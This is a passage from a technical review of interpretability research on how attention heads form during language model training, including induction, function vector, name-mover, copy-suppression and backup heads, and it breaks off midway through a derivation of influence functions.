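This is good evidence that a model can replace individual heads without changing how it solves a task, at least for this one. The evidence is weakest for the first step, where any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could qualify. The measure for that step also combines the two types, so it would barely change if a head switched from one to the other, as L6.H1 did in OLMoE. The balance between the types can also differ between models, since the circuit in Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads but those in the larger models do.

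Tigges and colleagues also used the Jaccard index to compare the full circuits over time. The circuits gained and lost parts at every checkpoint but gradually became more like the final one, and those of larger models tended to be more stable. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints, as Xu did, cannot distinguish this gradual drift from a sudden reorganisation.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model for heads that retrieve information from earlier in the context. The model had about 100 of these heads for the first 2 trillion tokens of training, then the number rose sharply to between 300 and 449. This was a single run, so the cause could be its learning rate schedule or a change in its data.

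A change in data does not always affect which heads do induction. In Xu's companion paper, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained on one collection of web text and then on another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold at the end of each phase, so the Jaccard index was 1. But this was a mild test, because the second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens and both collections consist of English web pages.

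Which heads perform a given function also depends on the random seed. The companion paper reports six runs of training a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The heads identified were in the first layer in one run and in the last few layers in the others. Xu's three 1B models each come from a single run, so different heads would probably leave and join in another run, and the mix of the two fates might also differ.

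No one seems to have independently replicated Xu's result yet. Pythia's many checkpoints and the PolyPythia reruns would be well suited to a replication, which should test whole repeated sequences and ordinary text as well as Xu's isolated pairs. The companion paper confirmed on web text that OLMoE's final induction heads matter much more than random heads in the same layers, but Xu did not repeat this check at the earlier checkpoints, where the turnover happens.

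## Do function vector heads develop from induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction and function vector scores through the training of seven Pythia models and found that many function vector heads score high on induction earlier in training. It is much less clear that they need this early stage. If these heads really change roles, former induction heads can become function vector heads as well as the attention sinks and duplicate-token heads that Xu describes.

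### How to find a function vector head

In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the right answer is "late". Shuffling the example answers gives "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which has the same words and format but no longer shows that the task is to give opposites. A function vector head is an attention head whose usual output can restore that information.

Yin and Steinhardt use a method from Todd and colleagues (2024). On the shuffled prompts, they replace the head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single prompt, so what remains mainly reflects the task. For a head *h*, the function vector score is

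$$\text{score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,i}\Big[P\big(y_i \mid \tilde{p}_i,\ h := \bar{h}_t\big) - P\big(y_i \mid \tilde{p}_i\big)\Big], \qquad \bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is a correct prompt for task *t*, *p̃*ᵢ is a shuffled one and *y*ᵢ is its right answer. If the probability of "late" rises from 0.05 on the shuffled prompt to 0.12 after the replacement (invented values), this prompt contributes 0.07. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 100 prompts for each of 26 tasks and kept other tasks for their ablation tests.

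The function vector score measures the effect of a head's output in few-shot prompts, regardless of where the head attends. The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends in random text, so one head can score high on both. The function vector score also depends on the rest of the model, because later layers must have learned the answer and how to use the task information. A head might carry that information for some time before its score rises.

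### Which heads does few-shot accuracy depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The overlap tells us little about the smallest models, since 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is one head.

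The scores are still related. In most models, the function vector heads rank at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. Disabling the top induction heads therefore also disables some heads that carry task information. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of one kind but spared any that were in the top 2% of the other, a procedure they call ablation with exclusion.

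| Heads disabled | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Above 1 billion parameters, about the same as disabling random heads | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | A large drop, especially in larger models | The smaller effect, though the gap narrows with size |

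Without the exclusion, disabling induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads. Much of that effect came from heads that scored high as both induction heads and function vector heads, which may explain why induction heads seemed more important in earlier studies. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in Pythia 70M.

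*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters to two variants. One variant grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying layers in the middle, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, as in earlier work, few-shot performance depended more on function vector heads, and token-loss difference more on induction heads. But disabling larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the two variants than in the ordinary model. The small role of induction heads in few-shot tasks therefore depends partly on how a model is built.

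Ablating a whole group also shows only its net effect, which can hide heads that work against each other. Wang (*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, 2026) searched three Pythia models for heads that respond to the example labels. The models had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers, such as "answer A if the sum is above 7". Across six combinations of model and task, Wang counted 54 cases of a head supporting the right answer and 27 of a head suppressing it. In Pythia 410M on one task, ablating the supporting heads lowered the right answer's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and ablating both groups together barely changed it.

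Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations, but Pythia 410M started at only 54.6% on a task with two possible answers. Wang also selected heads by a different test from Yin and Steinhardt. Their score averages over many tasks, so it ranks a head low if the head mostly suppresses right answers. More generally, a head's role can change with the task. In Pythia 410M, a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on a number rule supported it when the task was to give opposites. A single function vector score therefore averages over roles that may differ.

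### Induction scores rise first

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction scores and function vector scores at eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction scores rise sharply near step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, then level off or decline slightly. Function vector scores start to rise near step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and keep rising slowly until training ends at step 143,000. These timings are approximate because each model was measured at only eight checkpoints.

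Many heads that ended training with high function vector scores had early induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction, and those that ended as induction heads had low function vector scores throughout training.

This one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when the first induction heads form, there are no strong function vector heads that could turn into them. A function vector head could only become an induction head later in training, so one would look for this change among heads that start doing induction late, such as those Xu found in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE.

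Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear, long before function vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads provide the early gains and function vector heads the later ones. Alternatively, some heads may already carry task information, but too little to raise their function vector scores noticeably.

Function vector heads also emerge later than induction heads in the three large models Kapl and colleagues studied. During training, few-shot performance rose while token-loss difference fell, because predictions early in a text improved more than later ones. By the end, the grown model had higher induction scores and lower function vector scores than the ordinary model, yet it did better on few-shot tasks. A model with stronger function vector heads is therefore not always better at learning from examples.

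### An early version, or one head with two jobs?

The attention pattern of an induction head suggests how it could become a function vector head. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the last token is a colon, so an induction head attends to the tokens after the earlier colons, "cold" and "short". These are the example answers, and a head needs information from them to identify the task. The induction head already attends to the right places, so it might only have to change what it passes on. In Wang's experiments, the heads that support the right answer place 34% to 52% of their attention on the example labels.

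One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures about how the heads are related is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, a model first learns the simpler induction mechanism, then replaces it in some heads with one that works better on few-shot tasks. The training histories of individual heads fit this well, and so does the later appearance of function vector heads, in slightly deeper layers. In larger models, at the end of training, induction heads without high function vector scores also matter little for few-shot accuracy, as one would expect if a better mechanism had replaced them. But some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, so at least some don't need to go through an induction stage themselves.

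The other conjecture is that a function vector head still performs induction but combines it with some other mechanism. Its induction score would then fall only because its attention is now divided between several uses. This would explain why induction and function vector scores are correlated without any head having to stop performing induction.

Yin and Steinhardt object that few-shot accuracy still drops when they disable only function vector heads without high induction scores. If the combination were essential, those heads should matter less. The objection is not decisive, because they leave out only the top 2% of heads by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 20 heads, so a head at the 95th percentile, which ranks about 51st, could still be among those disabled. Many of the disabled heads may therefore do some induction.

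A better reason to doubt this conjecture is that the induction score is measured on random text, which contains no few-shot task. If a head still did induction whenever it was useful, its score on that text would not have to fall. To test whether a head still does induction despite its lower score, one could disable it late in training and measure whether the model gets worse at continuing repeated text.

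### Induction over meanings and roles

Some heads work like induction heads but operate on something more abstract than exact tokens. According to a summary by Şahin and colleagues, the semantic induction heads of Ren and colleagues (2024) extract relations, and the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues (2025) copy lexical units. A lexical unit can be a whole word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

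*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes symbolic induction heads, which predict an abstract role. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern, such as "sun map sun" and "pen hat pen", followed by "cup fox". The model had to answer "cup", because the third word repeats the first. Under the other rule tested, the third word repeats the second, so the answer is "fox". The words are arbitrary, so the model cannot rely on which words usually occur together. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

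Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves this in three stages. Heads in early layers mark each word's role in the pattern, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the word with that role. To find the symbolic induction heads, they copied a head's output from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted toward the first prompt's rule.

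Scores on this test were almost unrelated to prefix-matching scores (*r* = 0.13) but correlated strongly with function vector scores (*r* = 0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. That conclusion may be too strong, because they calculated both scores from the same two rules. A head that carries the rule would score high on both, whatever it does in translation or other tasks. Still, the result suggests that function vector heads could do a kind of induction in which roles take the place of tokens.

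Function vector heads would then work like induction heads, but that would not show that one develops from the other. Yang and colleagues studied only the finished model, so they did not observe how their symbolic induction heads formed. Some of these heads could still have done ordinary induction earlier in training, despite the weak correlation with prefix matching. Şahin and colleagues provide some evidence from training, having found that concept induction heads still develop when training discourages copying.

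### Why a falling score does not prove reuse

Suppose a head's induction score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while its function vector score rises. Training may have adapted the induction weights to the new function, or it may have overwritten them almost completely, in which case they did not help the head learn that function. The head's input may also have changed. An induction head depends on the output of previous-token heads, so its induction score can fall even if its own weights stay the same.

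A head's layer and initial weights might also suit it to both functions from the start. Şahin and colleagues found evidence of this for induction. They inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which contains previous-token information, into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest by the end of training. If initial weights influence function vector heads in a similar way, a head could develop both functions in turn without the first contributing to the second.

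One could test reuse directly by pausing a Pythia model's training between the two stages, at about step 8,000, resetting the strongest induction heads to their initial weights, and then continuing training. A control run would reset other heads in the same layers. If function vector heads reuse induction weights, they should form later or end up weaker than in the control run. Resetting only the query-key weights or only the output-value weights would show which of the two is reused.

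Such a test would have to track every head, because other heads might take over the lost function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes such compensation in Pythia 160M, where some heads' induction scores fell considerably while others' rose.

A separate question is whether function vector heads depend on other heads doing induction first. Testing this would require preventing all heads from doing induction from the start of training. The clamping method of Singh and colleagues, which fixes chosen activations throughout training, could be adapted to block the induction attention pattern instead of supplying it.

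Kapl and colleagues grew their model by adding layers that each started as an exact copy of an old one, so this is a rare case where we know that weights were reused. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve descend from heads 9 and 10 in layer 2 (counting from zero), which both already had high induction scores before the model first grew. The twelve strongest function vector heads descend from eight original heads, six of them from heads 13 and 15 in layer 3.

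The two kinds of head therefore have different main ancestors. This fits poorly with the idea that the strongest early induction heads become the main function vector heads. But Kapl and colleagues did not trace the induction scores of the later function vector heads, so the two heads in layer 3 may have had an induction stage too. They also trained only one model of each kind. Future work could study copies of the same head, since one copy might keep doing induction while another becomes a function vector head.

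### Training with weaker induction

Şahin and colleagues came close to testing whether the model needs induction first by leaving repeated pairs out of the loss, a training method they call Hapax. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80% early in training, and their scores then declined. In the Hapax model, only one head reached that level, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

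Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the answer is not part of the question, with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks, such as judging sentiment, have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. They therefore repeated the test without any examples that shared the question's answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, right answer excluded | Hapax, right answer excluded |
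|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 4 linguistic tasks | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| 8 translation tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The Hapax model's overall lead in the last two columns partly reflects its reluctance to copy. When none of the examples has the right answer, copying an answer from them is always wrong. On the sentiment task, excluding the right answer reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7%. The linguistic and translation tasks allow a fairer comparison because excluding the answer barely changes them. The Hapax model also did better on average on those tasks, although both models were poor at translation.

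Function vector heads still developed in the Hapax model, and its few-shot accuracy still depended on them. When the right answer was excluded, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two larger models and in runs with two other random seeds. This is good evidence that function vector heads can form without the usual sudden rise of induction heads, and it counts against a strong version of the idea that induction is a necessary first stage.

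It doesn't show that they can form without any induction, because some prefix matching remained. When Şahin and colleagues also left near-matches out of the loss, average accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the right answer excluded, both below the ordinary model's. But that version trained on less than half of the tokens, which could also explain the drop.

These runs followed Pythia's settings but stopped at step 19,900, soon after the point near step 16,000 where Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector scores in Pythia begin to rise. Induction could still affect how strong function vector heads become over the remaining 120,000 or so steps of a full run.

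## Where do name-mover, copy-suppression and backup heads come from?

Name-mover heads probably develop from heads that copy names indiscriminately. The heads that suppress a wrongly copied name form later and seem to start almost from nothing. The evidence for both comes mainly from one task in a few Pythia models. Nobody seems to have followed backup heads through training, so their origin is unknown.

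### The circuit for "Mary and John"

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually score this task by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small's average difference is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

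*Interpretability in the Wild* attributes most of this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", the circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads record the position of the first. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") use this signal to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then copy "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads therefore determine which name the circuit outputs. When the researchers disrupted the signal from these heads, the name-mover heads attended more to the first "John". The name-mover heads' own weights would copy almost any name. In more than 95% of tests, the name a name-mover head read was among the five tokens it favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. During training, a head could therefore copy names for some time before other heads steer it to the right one.

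The circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's logit difference, but the explanation is incomplete. A search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### Backup heads

The three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small are L9.H6, L9.H9 and L10.H0. Disabling all three at once reduced the logit difference by only about 5%. The eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the answer are called backup name-mover heads.

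Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name-mover heads. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. They look more like a mixed group of copying heads than a set that training produced specifically to serve as backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one of the clearer cases, L10.H6. In the intact model, this head already puts 29% of its attention on "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. It adds 0.21 when the main name-mover heads are disabled.

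### Copy suppression

Copy suppression explains part of the missing damage. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that L10.H7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the negative name-mover heads that lower the probability of "Mary", also works in ordinary text, where it suppresses words that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10.H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

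McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behavior is copy suppression by removing everything else it does. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text. The head's weights are also consistent with copy suppression. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

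A head like this can make up for the loss of name-mover heads without learning anything new. The table shows how, with invented contributions to the logit difference.

| Source | Intact model | Name-mover heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | +3.0 | 0 |
| Copy-suppression heads | −1.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The name-mover heads contributed 3.0, but disabling them removes only 1.5, because the copy-suppression heads no longer have a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two main copy-suppression heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

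When the name-mover heads copy "Mary", the copy-suppression heads attend more to that name and lower its logit, whereas the backup heads attend less to it. Disabling the name-mover heads therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that causes the backup heads' response, but the response mostly does not depend on the part of the name-mover heads' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary".

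### Three possible origins

Specialised heads could arise in at least three ways, each of which implies a different history for the head.

| Origin | Expected history |
|---|---|
| From a general copying or induction head | The head copies many kinds of token, or scores high on prefix matching, before it specialises. A future copy-suppression head first raises the logit of copied tokens, then lowers it. |
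| From a backup head | The head contributes little at first but responds strongly if the leading heads are disabled. It takes over when they weaken. |
| Separately | The head does almost nothing on relevant text until it starts its final role. |

Different heads may have different origins, and one head could go through more than one of these stages. For example, a backup head could start out as a general copying head. Heads can change roles during training, since some induction heads become duplicate-token heads and many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier on.

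Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads emerge in Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, regardless of model size. Copy-suppression heads emerge over a similar period, but their speed and strength vary. Most of the models' induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, so a general copying ability could come first. But these dates alone don't show where the later heads come from, because the study scored a head at a checkpoint only if it was part of the circuit then, which leaves out what the head did before joining.

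The copy-suppression heads also have a different effect in Pythia, where they help by lowering the logit of "John". In GPT-2 Small they lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary". Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names already have high logits before these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that appears twice.

### A period when the model prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John"; random guessing would score 50%. In Pythia 160M, this accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), then recovered to nearly 100%. In the two larger models, it fell to 29.3% and 36.3%.

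Pythia 160M was improving overall at the time. Its loss on a fixed sample of Pile text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.80 at step 5,000. The error is also smaller than the 31.7% accuracy makes it seem. At the low point, the model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on nearly 99% of prompts.

The same dip appeared in all nine 160-million-parameter PolyPythia runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined. Three runs varied the random seed, three the data order and three the initial weights. Their lowest accuracies ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. Replacing the second "John" with a third name, so that no name appeared twice, raised the logit difference in every run, by 1.08 on average. The preference for "John" therefore depends on the repetition and does not come from one unusual training run. Dahiya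 and Blondin tested only the models' behaviour in these runs, so the results do not show that the same kinds of head are responsible each time.

The dip also persisted with new names, new sentence patterns and two-token names. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, Pythia 160M chose the right name only 3% of the time.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose normal output made the answer worse at the low point. They selected 21 of 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia 1B. They replaced each selected head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over sentences without a repeated name. They used different names and sentence patterns for choosing the heads, calculating the averages and measuring the result.

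This raised the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, and by 0.18 in a separate 160M model trained for the study to provide more frequent checkpoints. A stricter measure also required "Mary" to gain on an unrelated third name. On that measure, the gain was clearly above zero only in the official 160M and 410M models.

A second experiment tested whether these heads copy names. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name there. In Pythia 160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The other models showed smaller changes in the same directions. This is good evidence of copying, because a head that only signalled "this name is repeated" would not have switched to the new name.

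They also compared the selected heads with 200 other groups of heads, matched for how much they attended to the names and how strongly they affected the output. In the official 160M model, replacing the selected group raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any matched group raised it by at most 0.06. In their own 160M model, the selected group had an effect of 0.319, and the largest effect from a matched group was 0.316. The evidence for a specific set of copying heads is therefore much stronger in the official model.

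### How the suppressing head changes

In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin then found the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary", and traced it back through training. In Pythia 160M this head is L8.H9. The table shows how much it attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and its direct effect on the logit of "John".

| Step | Attention to second "John" | Direct effect on "John" |
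|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head does almost nothing on this task until step 2,000, then changes abruptly within 1,000 steps. To test whether this change matters, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point and changed nothing else.

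| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| At the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Share recovered with eight random heads instead | −5% | 11% | 6% |

For Pythia 160M, the share is (0.85 + 0.75) / (3.79 + 0.75), or about 35%. The random heads show that final weights do not help much in general, even when eight heads are transplanted instead of one. Dahiya and Blondin left the most important heads for writing "Mary" out of the random set, so the comparison is only with unrelated heads. The excluded heads do matter, since in Pythia 410M, transplanting the suppressing head together with the eight heads that write "Mary" most strongly recovered 88% of the improvement.

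Another control tested whether the early head was just a weak version of the final one. Multiplying its output by 16 raised accuracy in Pythia 160M only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The head therefore had to learn where to attend and what to write, not just become stronger. The transplanted head works with the early model's residual stream, so at the low point that stream must already contain much of the information the head needs to find the repeated name.

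The suppressing head is important to the finished circuit, but the models can still do the task without it. Replacing its output at the end of training lowers the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 in the three models, yet accuracy stays at 78%, 90% and 99%.

### Did the suppressing head start as a copying head?

None of the three suppressing heads is among the copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected at the low point. In the table for L8.H9, the effect on "John" is slightly negative from the start, with no sign that the head first copied the name. This fits a separate origin better than a change from copying to suppression. But the measurements cover only one task, so L8.H9 could have done induction or something else on other text. Its prefix-matching score at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would help settle this.

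It is also unclear whether L8.H9 is a copy-suppression head in McDougall and colleagues' sense. It attends to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do, and directly lowers the logit of "John", as copy-suppression heads do in Pythia. A copy-suppression head should attend to "John" because earlier layers predict it. One test would be to disable the copying heads in the finished model and check whether L8.H9 attends less to "John".

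McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why heads like L10.H7 form:

- to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads
- to stop the model from being overconfident
- to stop it from repeating the current token, which is a risk in models that use the same matrix to encode tokens and to compute logits

The Pythia results best fit the idea that copy suppression corrects earlier copying. Pythia uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and "John" had a probability of only 2.4% just before L8.H9 became active, so overconfidence was hardly the problem in these sentences.

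A suppressing head can lower the loss only if something else first makes the wrong token more likely, which may be why suppression develops later. Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether this dependence or the training data determines the order. They trained small models on encyclopedia text mixed with sentences like the one about Mary and John, and tested them on new names. With 5% or 15% of such sentences, accuracy fell below 50% and then rose to about 90%. With 30%, there was no dip, though final accuracy was only 76%. The proportion of such sentences in the training data therefore seems to affect whether accuracy dips.

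Two more models, trained on ordinary web text with no added sentences, came to favour the repeated name, but neither learned to strongly prefer the correct one. Ordinary text can therefore produce the harmful copying of repeated names, but learning to suppress it may require more training or a larger model.

In Dahiya and Blondin's own 160M model, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, but a larger group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Something else may therefore have started the recovery in that run.

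Suppression also came late in two GPT-2 models with published checkpoints. At step 1,500, both models strongly preferred the repeated name, and replacing the head that later did the suppressing changed almost nothing. That head was L10.H10 in one model and L10.H7 in the other, so the same role developed in different heads. A similar dip occurred on a factual recall task in which another answer competes with the right one, but the researchers found none for subject-verb agreement.

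### From copying heads to name-mover heads

The evidence on name-mover heads instead suggests that they began as general copying heads. In Pythia 160M, L4.H6 and L5.H9 are among the five heads that do most to favour the wrong name, "John", at the low point. Tigges and colleagues identify L4.H6 as a name-mover head from about 4 billion tokens, which is almost exactly when the low point occurs. If both papers used the same version of the model, this head was copying the wrong name at about the time it began to qualify as a name-mover head. L5.H9 is the head that raises the probability of the next item in a series for most of training, so copying may precede that role too.

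In the official 160M model, the group of copying heads later became useful. Replacing their output raised the logit difference at the low point but eventually lowered it. This is consistent with the heads continuing to copy names while other heads learned to direct them to "Mary". The copying heads themselves may also have changed, and the other 160M model did not develop in the same way.

The effect of the information at the second "John" reversed in a similar way. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream there in layers 3 to 5, the logit difference rose by 0.95 at the low point but fell by 4.12 at the end of training. Replacing it with random vectors of the same size had almost the same effect at both times. The finished model thus depends on information that was harmful earlier. An S-inhibition step that develops late would explain this. Tigges and colleagues measured this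 step in Pythia models, but only at checkpoints where every part of the circuit was already present, so they did not observe how it first developed.

A link to induction heads in particular is less certain. Two of the three early induction heads that Xu names in Pythia 1B, L5.H7 and L7.H1, are among the 22 copying heads. An overlap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this only hints at a link.

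### Is redundancy a result of dropout?

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work when parts of it are missing, so it might learn extra heads that can take over for others.

Later work makes it unlikely that dropout is the main cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single heads in Pythia 1B, also trained without dropout, and measured the results on a million tokens of the Pile. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia too, but it was weaker than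 in GPT-2. Dropout could strengthen these effects, although the two model families also differ in other ways.

Some self-repair can be explained without backup heads. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If disabling a head makes the stream smaller, LayerNorm scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Another part of self-repair comes from small sets of neurons.

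*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model, as with copy suppression. When researchers varied the strength of one part of the model in the name task, seven heads responded according to the paper's rule, and all seven worked against that part. Such heads affect every ordinary prediction, so training can shape them without removing any part of the model.

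This explanation fits copy-suppression heads better than backup heads, which copy the right name themselves. For backup heads, a simpler possibility is that several heads learn to copy names in parallel, and the strongest ones then reduce how much the others attend to the names. Singh and colleagues' small models ended up with more induction heads than the task required, and learned faster with the extra heads than with only one. If the same holds for name-mover heads, backup heads could be extra heads left over from learning.

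### Can a backup head be promoted?

No published study seems to have followed backup heads through training. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may keep performance steady when a head loses its role, but they leave the mechanism to future work. A backup head such as L10.H6 could plausibly take over because it already attends to the right name. If the leading heads weakened during training, it would contribute more immediately, before its own weights changed. This would explain how it takes over, but not how it learned to copy names.

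A head that replaces another during training was not necessarily its backup. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one such replacement in Pythia 1B's circuit for subject-verb agreement. Early in training, L15.H7 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Later, L13.H7 carries most of it, and the neurons that had worked with L15.H7 gradually switch to L13.H7. L13.H7 cannot have been a backup for L15.H7 in the usual sense, because it is two layers earlier and so cannot respond when L15.H7 is disabled.

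L4.H6 in Pythia 160M is a good head for testing whether backup heads are promoted to name-mover heads, because it stops acting as a name-mover head at about 30 billion tokens, near step 14,000. One could disable it at each checkpoint from step 4,000 onwards and record which heads in later layers respond. The heads that eventually replace L4.H6 should already respond strongly while it is still active if they are promoted backups, but should respond little until they take over if they form separately.

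## How do influence functions trace behaviour to training examples?

Leave-one-out retraining measures what one text contributed to a model by training the model again without that text and seeing what changes. Doing this for every passage in a training set of 365 million would take 365 million training runs, and several times as many to average out the differences between random seeds. Influence functions use the gradients of a single trained model to estimate this change.

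Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply them to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

### From the weight of one example to the model's behaviour

Suppose that training on *N* examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss *J*(θ). Instead of removing an example *z*, one gives it a little extra weight ε and asks how the best parameters move:

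$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the shift in the parameters:

$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

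*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how the training loss curves around θ*. The extra weight on *z* pushes the parameters against the gradient of the loss on *z*. The same push moves them much further in flat directions than in steeply curved ones, where even a small move raises the loss on the other examples a lot.

The last step is the chain rule. If *f* is the quantity of interest, the influence of *z* on *f* is

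$$I_f(z) = \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

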